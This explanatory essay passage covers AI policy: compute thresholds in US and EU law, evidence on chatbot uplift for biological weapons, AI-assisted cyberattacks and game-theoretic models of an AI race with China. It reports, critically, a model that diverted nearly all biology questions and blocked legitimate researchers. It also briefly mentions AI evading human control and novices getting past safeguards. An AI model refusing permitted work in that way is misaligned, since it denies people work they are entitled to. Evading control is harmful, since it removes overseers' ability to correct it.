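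The AI Act broadly works this way. A company whose model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission, but it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should ignore compute. If hiring software discriminates, for example, the law should regulate its use in hiring, however small the model is. This answers much of Hooker's complaint about present harms, at least in Europe, where such rules exist.

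Their defence of the threshold as a filter addresses false alarms better than misses. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the company only has to do some tests and paperwork. If a dangerous model stays below it, the second stage never begins unless officials notice the model some other way. The Commission can designate smaller models, but Biden's order included no equivalent power. The case for a filter therefore depends on the most dangerous models also being among those that used the most compute.

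In 2024 that was a reasonable assumption. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* pointed out that the leading language models had consistently used the most training compute, and that companies were still scaling up. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, replied to this kind of argument in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He argued that everyone short of chips, from start-ups to Chinese companies under export controls, was already looking for ways to use less compute, and that thresholds gave them one more reason. Ball was right about the direction, but the extra incentive is probably small, since a company that can halve a bill of $100 million already has a strong reason to do so.

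### California's second attempt

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three prominent academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him on what to do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorted possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer (such as number of employees), the cost of the model (including compute), the model's performance on tests, or its impact (such as number of users). It advised legislators to start from what they wanted to prevent. For example, a threshold should be based on tests of dangerous abilities if the law is meant to prevent misuse, and on the number of users if it is meant to prevent large-scale disruption.

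They acknowledged that test results and user numbers arrive late. A developer that learns only after release that the law applies cannot change how it trained the model. Compute can be measured early and fairly easily, but it does not measure how many people will use a model or for what. They concluded that compute "should not be used alone" and that, if legislators used it at all, it would probably work best as an easy first screen. Their position was close to Heim and Koessler's, though much less enthusiastic. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. The commenters disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth having, but everyone who discussed the thresholds accepted that they had significant flaws. The final version was more critical than the draft.

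Even this careful report simplified the bill it was meant to improve on. It describes SB 1047 as using the cost of training and omits the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom, Wiener and Horowitz had all been arguing about.

Newsom signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but included the compute used for any later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer. Every company above the threshold must publish certain information about its new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

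SB 53 partly follows the experts' advice. Its duties are mostly about disclosure, which suits a filter as crude as training compute, and the heaviest ones also depend on the developer's revenue. But Bommasani and colleagues had warned against general measures of company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a very influential model. A similar company in California could escape the heavier duties because its revenue was too low and the lighter ones because it used too little compute.

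### More capability from less compute

Better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that, for language models, they have halved the compute needed about every nine months. If that rate held for the three years after Biden's order, developers in late 2026 would need only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth as much, to get abilities that required 10^26 FLOP when the order was issued. That is below even the European threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), one of the fullest arguments for compute rules, says that progress in hardware and software will erode many such measures.

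DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows how much training compute a model can save by using only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and the rule of thumb counts only those in use. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. It is also less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat on many standard tests. An official who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

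Heim and Koessler report that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so more small companies can exceed a fixed threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. A static threshold can catch more of these harmless models over time while also missing more dangerous ones. Raising it would exclude some of the harmless models but let more dangerous ones through.

A developer can also gain capability from a model that somebody else has trained. In distillation, the developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability without repeating its training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such models may stay below the thresholds, and adds that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in its original training. The AI Act's rule on artificial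 training data covers some of this, but the compute is difficult to count when the stronger model belongs to another company.

Computation at the time of use is a bigger gap in training-compute thresholds. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better when they work longer. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer, and about a hundred times as much if it first produced 100,000 tokens of working. Its training compute would be the same in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use.

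Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later stages of training usually took about 1 percent as much, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. They estimated that those stages could still improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold of 10^26. They expected later improvements to remain gradual. Developers of reasoning models have since put much more computation into the later stages, which weakens the case for counting only pre-training.

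GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest sign of the change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4. If OpenAI had kept to the industry's earlier trend of a fourfold increase every year, it would have used nearly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5 was among the most capable models in the world, but by this estimate it was still below the threshold that Biden's order had set for models beyond the frontier.

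Outside checks on compute may also get harder. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulated developers who spread their training over many sites, each below the monitoring threshold of a proposed international agreement. In the simulation, 625 such sites matched the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Reaching 10^25 FLOP over an ordinary 100-megabit connection cost about three times as much as training in one place, which would deter a business but perhaps not a government.

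A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is still probably building something regulators should know about. But a low compute total has become much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### The thresholds in late 2026

Only two of the four American and European thresholds are in force.

| Law | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 10^26 FLOP | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
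| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |

The European rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine their developers from August 2026. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a paper from October 2026, still gives it as 10^25. In California, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

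## Biological weapons as the leading example of AI misuse

Biden's executive order set a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general threshold. It was set lower because, by the autumn of 2023, officials in Washington saw biology as the clearest case of how AI could help someone kill large numbers of people. A European code of practice and a Californian law have since put biological weapons first on their lists of dangers.

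### Knowledge as the missing ingredient

The argument starts from the premise that some people might like to cause an epidemic, but very few of them know how. If ignorance is what stops the rest, a chatbot that answers expert questions will increase the number of people who could cause one, even if nobody's intentions change. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a person gets from AI beyond what a search engine or textbook would give. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

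How much a chatbot increases the number of capable attackers depends on who already has the knowledge. Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and that ten of them have the practical skill and the materials. If only one of the ten also knows what to do, a chatbot that tells everybody raises the number of capable attackers from one to ten. But people with laboratory skills have usually studied biology. If nine of the ten already know what to do, the chatbot adds only one. In both cases, the other 990 still cannot carry out an attack unless the chatbot can also coach them through the practical work.

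The simple version of the model therefore leaves out practical skill, materials and the chance of getting caught, and it takes the number of people with bad intentions as given. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that attackers differ. Lone actors mostly gain information, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to act on it. Insiders can get around many safeguards even if a chatbot refuses to help them. States already employ experts, so they may gain less in relative terms, although a modest gain could matter more in their hands.

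### A forecast for the Senate

Some of the people who presented this model to officials had worked on catastrophic pandemics for years. Open Philanthropy had funded biosecurity since the mid-2010s, alongside its grants on AI, so specialists were already studying the worst possible outbreaks when chatbots became popular. In June 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and obtained information relevant to misuse. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show what the students would have found with a search engine.

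Jason Matheny of RAND had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March, but senators repeated the testimony that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he classed bias, privacy and misinformation as short-term risks, and threats to humanity from autonomous systems as long-term ones. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium term, two to three years away, when AI might help people cause destruction on a large scale, "particularly in the domain of biology". Biology was partly a way to introduce legislators to the long-term risks, which he said were too abstract for policymakers to deal with easily. He suggested that it might be best to approach them through nearer risks that would "serve as practice".

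Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. They found that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps that textbooks do not cover, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He gave the findings only at a "very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. This was reasonable, since a full account might have helped an attacker, but it meant that outside scientists could not check the study as they had checked the calculations on nuclear winter.

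Others soon repeated the forecast without some of its conditions. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes the timeline of two to three years but not the clause about guardrails. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that a number of them had put the timeline at two years and that "it may be shorter". The next day, a headline on TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) described the danger as a possible cause of human extinction, which Amodei had put in a different category with a later date.

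Politicians in both parties were alarmed about AI and biological weapons, and such agreement is rare in AI policy. A senator can worry about terrorists without taking a view on discrimination, labour or the power of technology companies. When Senator Chuck Schumer held his forum on AI risk that December, his office's guest list included a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's head of preparedness and Rocco Casagrande, the executive chairman of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

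### Biology at the head of the list

Biden signed his order three months after Amodei testified, and its definition of a dangerous model followed the same reasoning. Its first example was a model that would substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Later texts also listed these weapons first but changed the wording.

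| Text | First danger listed | Dangers listed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Lowering the barrier to CBRN weapons for non-experts | Cyberattack; evading human control |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | Loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon | Cyberattack and other crimes without human oversight; evading control |

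The Californian law covers such dangers only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The European code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Biden's order also addressed access to materials, which the simple model omits. It told agencies that fund biological research to require their grantees to buy custom-made DNA from suppliers that screen purchases for dangerous sequences. Because screening restricts materials, it is useful even if chatbots turn out to give attackers no help. Trump revoked the order but later called for screening in his AI Action Plan. In September 2026, the physician Céline Gounder still listed gaps in DNA screening among the weaknesses of American policy.

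AI companies wrote this simplified model of risk into their own rules. Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, required stronger protection for any AI model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. In May 2025 the company applied that protection to Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted as a precaution, without claiming proof that their models had reached the threshold.

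### The first uplift studies

By then there had been two sizeable experiments. In one, RAND divided 36 people into 12 teams of three and asked them to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Specialists scored the plans for viability and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without chatbots. Teams with one chatbot did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly worse.

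RAND published this result in January 2024. In a preliminary account in October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his order, it had reported that chatbots offered guidance that could help in planning an attack, but left open whether this guidance went beyond what was already online. The order was therefore in force before the comparison was ready. RAND deserves credit for publishing a finding that weakened the case its own president had made to the Senate.

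OpenAI's experiment, also published in January 2024, had 100 participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists this result in its table of earlier studies as at most mild uplift, and not significant. With only about 25 experts in each arm, the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest effect. The experts gained more than the students, although the risk model in Biden's order is about non-experts.

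Critics thought policy had gone further than such results justified. In December 2024 Aidan Peppin, Sara Hooker and colleagues reviewed the research and found it immature, often speculative and weak in its methods. They concluded that the AI models of the time did not pose an immediate biological risk. This was an accurate description of the evidence in 2023 and 2024. Senators had heard a forecast based on a confidential study, and the public experiments that followed did not find the effect.

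The usual reply is that nobody should wait for proof of the danger, because that proof might be an epidemic. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because long trials do not fit commercial release schedules. By the time a careful study of one model comes out, companies have usually released several better ones. This is a good argument for preparing safeguards and for measures such as DNA screening. It doesn't justify presenting a forecast as a finding, and it is a weaker argument for precautions that do a lot of harm themselves.

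When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company admitted that it had known this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August cut the number of diverted questions by about 85 percent, but professional biologists and drug developers still could not use the model for much of their work.

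### Good answers and unsuccessful experiments

In early 2025 AI models began to outscore biologists on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This did not show whether a beginner could use the answers.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90 percent of the participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the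 models' safeguards.

A laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

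So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. A trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent. The AI group did get further in 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

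In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result. Their median forecast for the AI group was 27 percent, more than five times the actual figure. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with a median of 40 percent, while the superforecasters' median was 16 percent. Officials who had relied on subject specialists for advice would have overestimated the AI group's performance.

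Parry and colleagues also asked how much such trials help predict an actual outbreak. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters would raise their estimate of the chance of a huge human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Those figures include laboratory accidents and are guesses about a rare event. But they suggest that even people who take the danger seriously do not expect attacks to increase in proportion to the number of people who could carry one out.

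### Whether skill or bad advice held the novices back

Sceptics took the trial as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire only by practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge is a weak basis for security because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI and so has some stake in the danger being real.

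Better evidence came a week later, when SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at one task that began with a decision made entirely on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group made the right decision, but only 12 of them, about one in five, then succeeded in the lab. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started the lab work with a workable plan, and 41 percent of those succeeded. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

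This weakens the reassuring reading of the trial but does not overturn it. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and some of those with bad plans might have failed anyway. But it means that a result from mid-2025 is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model released a year later, and no results are yet available from a laboratory trial of comparable size on the newer models.

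### Company evaluations in 2026

Most of the newer evidence comes from shorter tests of planning, and the results are mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a trial with 527 teams, in which 67 specialists judged the results without knowing which teams had used AI. The overall uplift was below the study's threshold for concern, and biological weapons gave the least cause for concern of the four kinds of weapon. The AI company Reflection ran a small test in November before releasing its model Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, for five hours each. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The test compared Beam with another AI model, so it measured what Beam would add to the existing danger but not how large that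 danger already was.

Anthropic's judgments are the most worrying. In August 2026 it said that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", which it explained as abilities the person could not find elsewhere. The company now uses two thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has crossed the first, CB-1, because the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judges that the model has not crossed the second, CB-2, which would require the model to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

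A threshold of this kind tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations, but is much harder to apply. Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to work on demanding projects with Mythos 5.2, released in November. Most participants said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model, yet none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic had never said what score would have counted as crossing it.

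Amodei's forecast of July 2023 has therefore come partly true. Models acquired much of the missing knowledge about when he predicted. The critics' first claim, that chatbots merely repeat what is on the internet, no longer holds for the best models. But "meaningfully help" is a weaker claim than filling in all the missing pieces, and the one large laboratory trial, held just as the period he had forecast began, found no significant benefit. No one has shown that many more people can now carry out a large attack.

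His forecast was also conditional on a lack of safeguards, so it is difficult to test. If no attack happens, the companies can credit their filters. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological safeguards did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026.

The known cases of suspicious use do not fit the assumption that attackers lack expertise very well. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. All involved scientists whose research could have helped develop weapons but might also have had legitimate purposes. A policy built around novices would tend to overlook such people. GovAI wants researchers to start designing trials that measure how much AI helps experts.

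### The rise of cyberattack

The idea that AI makes unskilled people dangerous has stronger support in computer crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026. A political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have taken several skilled people a year earlier. One group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

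Cyberattacks largely lack the barriers that protect people from biological attack. A hacker needs only a computer, and an AI system can carry out much of the attack itself, whereas a novice biologist needs a laboratory and materials and must still follow the AI's advice by hand. Researchers can also count the victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Most of the harm so far has been theft and spying, and a single successful biological attack could be far worse, which is why biology has kept its place in the laws despite a weaker record of actual misuse.

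Cyberattack was already on the official lists in 2023, usually after biology. In 2026, concern about it began to determine who could use a new model. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme it ran with the US government. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that without safeguards the model's abilities could cause serious damage, and used cybersecurity as the example even though Fable 5 was refusing almost every question about biology at the time.

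## The race with China as a model of AI competition

A government that takes precautions against dangerous AI may fear that a rival will skip them and get ahead. In Washington, the rival is nearly always China. Researchers built a mathematical model of this fear in 2013, long before this fear became common in Congress. Their model can support either trying to win the race or agreeing with China to slow it down.

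### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, which chance determines, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the race ends. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winning team's safety level, whatever precautions the other teams took. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

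A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.6. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0, and B can beat it with a safety level just under 0.5. B would then have almost a 50 percent chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of about 0.5. Letting A win would give B an 80 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.4, for an expected value of 0.32. B therefore chooses the lower safety level, and A has to reduce its own to stay ahead.

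A can stop at 0.5. To win, B would now have to go down to 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it. Letting A win is worth the same (0.5 × 0.4), so B gains nothing by going that low. A therefore wins, with an even chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if A had won with full precautions. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

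When everyone knows everyone's capability, the general rule is short:

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If A's lead shrank from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety would fall to about 0.17. If enmity fell to 0.3 instead, A could choose complete safety without being overtaken.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when capabilities are random. If they range evenly from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

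| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

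Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader has a reason to drop its precautions if it learns that a rival is close behind. But the last two columns show that once teams know their own capability, also knowing their rivals' can be safer if enmity is moderate.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or capability on such a scale. They also depend on strong assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, the first success settles the outcome, every team understands the danger, and all teams dislike each other equally. The competitors in the model are teams, and nothing in it refers to China or any other country.

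### Laggards, secrets and bargains

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe later applied the idea to states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states compete over time, and each can wait until it understands the technology better. In the 2013 model, with capabilities known, the leader is safest when its rival is far behind. In the later model, this holds only for some rivals. If the two states are moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

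A policy that keeps a hostile rival just behind the leader could therefore be more dangerous than a tie. This should concern American officials who want to restrict China's chips without crippling its AI industry.

The same researchers found that safer technology can increase the risk. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and both states consider that too dangerous to use. Engineers then reduce the chance to 10 percent, and one state decides to use it. The risk of a disaster has risen from zero to 10 percent, even though the system is safer. This effect can outweigh the benefit of safety research, but it does not always do so.

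Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) revisited the question of secrecy in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they are close. The paper found that openness is safer than each side knowing only its own strength, except when a small lead makes victory very likely. Whether governments should share information therefore depends on how decisive a small lead in AI would be, which is unknown.

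The leader and the laggard in a race may also be able to strike a bargain. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the UN's nuclear agency, the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep the pact even if no one enforces it. When the prize for coming first is large, however, the pact works only if the gap between them is moderate.

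### Two ways to make the leader safer

In the model, the leader is safer if its lead grows or if enmity between the competitors falls, and each approach has supporters in Washington. People who want to win the race try to widen the lead, for example by denying China chips, while people who want to slow the race try to reduce enmity.

The two terms, lead and enmity, affect each other. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If export controls then widen the lead to 0.3, but the other government resents them and enmity rises to 0.6, the leader's safety is still 0.5.

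For a larger lead to improve safety, the leader must also use it to take precautions. In the model it does so automatically, because it wants to avoid a disaster and has no reason to go faster than it must. A real government that widened its lead and then told its companies to hurry would gain no extra safety. Armstrong and colleagues leaned towards cooperation, suggesting that groups build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects.

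### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. The title stated the committee's position before anyone testified. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of a new Cold War and "the space race of the 21st century". Nobody mentioned the 2013 paper, but several of its assumptions came up.

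Mark Beall, who had helped to launch the Pentagon's AI centre and now lobbied for the AI Policy Network, told the committee that the United States was in two separate races: one with China for commercial, military and political advantage, and one towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of superintelligent systems whoever built them. He wanted the United States to outcompete China in the first race. For the second, he proposed secret government tests for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed close, a narrow dialogue with Beijing.

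Beall had prepared a stronger statement, which said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and suggested that a treaty might be necessary, but he did not read out either point. Later in the hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres again treated the two races as one. He called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century.

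Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He used the clip to argue that China was making an "all-out push" to dominate human-level AI and would use it to suppress Americans, and that nobody, American or Chinese, should release such AI until they knew it was safe. The film is about machines that escape human control, so it illustrates only the second point. He was working on a bill about safety, and that day he and Moolenaar introduced a separate bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models.

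The sharpest exchange was about the assumption that safety slows AI development. Representative Dusty Johnson said safety and speed seemed to conflict. Jack Clark of Anthropic disagreed, arguing that seat belts and airbags had made the car market bigger, and that reliable AI would likewise sell better. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, answered "Absolutely" when Johnson then asked him whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down.

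Clark's comparison works for features that customers can see and want, but less well for months of testing against a rare catastrophe, which a buyer may never notice. When another member asked about compulsory outside checks, Clark himself spoke of the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and thought it was too early to decide. His company had an interest in the answer, since it sells AI on its reputation for safety and was asking for tighter controls on chips for its Chinese competitors.

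The race also changed how members discussed domestic law. Darin LaHood asked whether letting American states regulate AI would inhibit the country in its competition with China. State rules on deepfakes or privacy protect residents from companies, but LaHood was asking about state regulation as a possible handicap. Beall agreed that thousands of state bills would slow the country down, though he also wanted federal safeguards. He said that relative speed was what mattered, and that the United States could accelerate, slow China down and "maintain that delta", meaning its lead.

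### Deterrence by sabotage

Three months before the hearing, three Americans had proposed a way to stop any country from winning the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence first, beginning with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They reasoned that since every government can expect this, none should try to build it first. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and, as Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, modelled it on nuclear deterrence.

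"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would arise from the rivalry without a treaty but would need maintenance. It recommends that governments say in advance how they would escalate, keep data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the data centres to avoid mistakes.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Cold War strategists wanted each side to be able to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a government has to act while its rival is still training a model, so it must recognise the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges, even though compute, chips and data centres are partly visible. DeepSeek-V3's modest training compute shows how little such measures may reveal about a model's ability.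 MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that there must be some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it must prevent smarter-than-human AI.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes racing, but objects that deterrence risks military escalation. If companies protected their projects against hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and any suspicion could become a reason for war.

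*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, answers critics of the plan by arguing that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. It also rejects the charge by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the threat is self-defence because a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war.

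The first reply is convincing about spying and preparation, but it does not show that an attack would stay limited. The second reply must apply to both sides. If Washington may treat a Chinese training run as an act of war, Beijing may treat an American one the same way, and American companies are closer to developing the technology.

### Whether talk of a race helps to start one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race was dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could make governments feel insecure, discourage them from cooperating and tempt them to neglect safety. An actual race would add the danger of conflict, since a losing state might attack the leader. A victory could also concentrate power in very few hands. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the model by Armstrong and colleagues well, and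 they had thanked him for helpful discussions of it. In that model's terms, he and Cave were warning that talk of a race raises enmity.

The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. Mahnken urged the committee to see the competition for AI "for what it is: a competition". The two governments were already fighting over chips.

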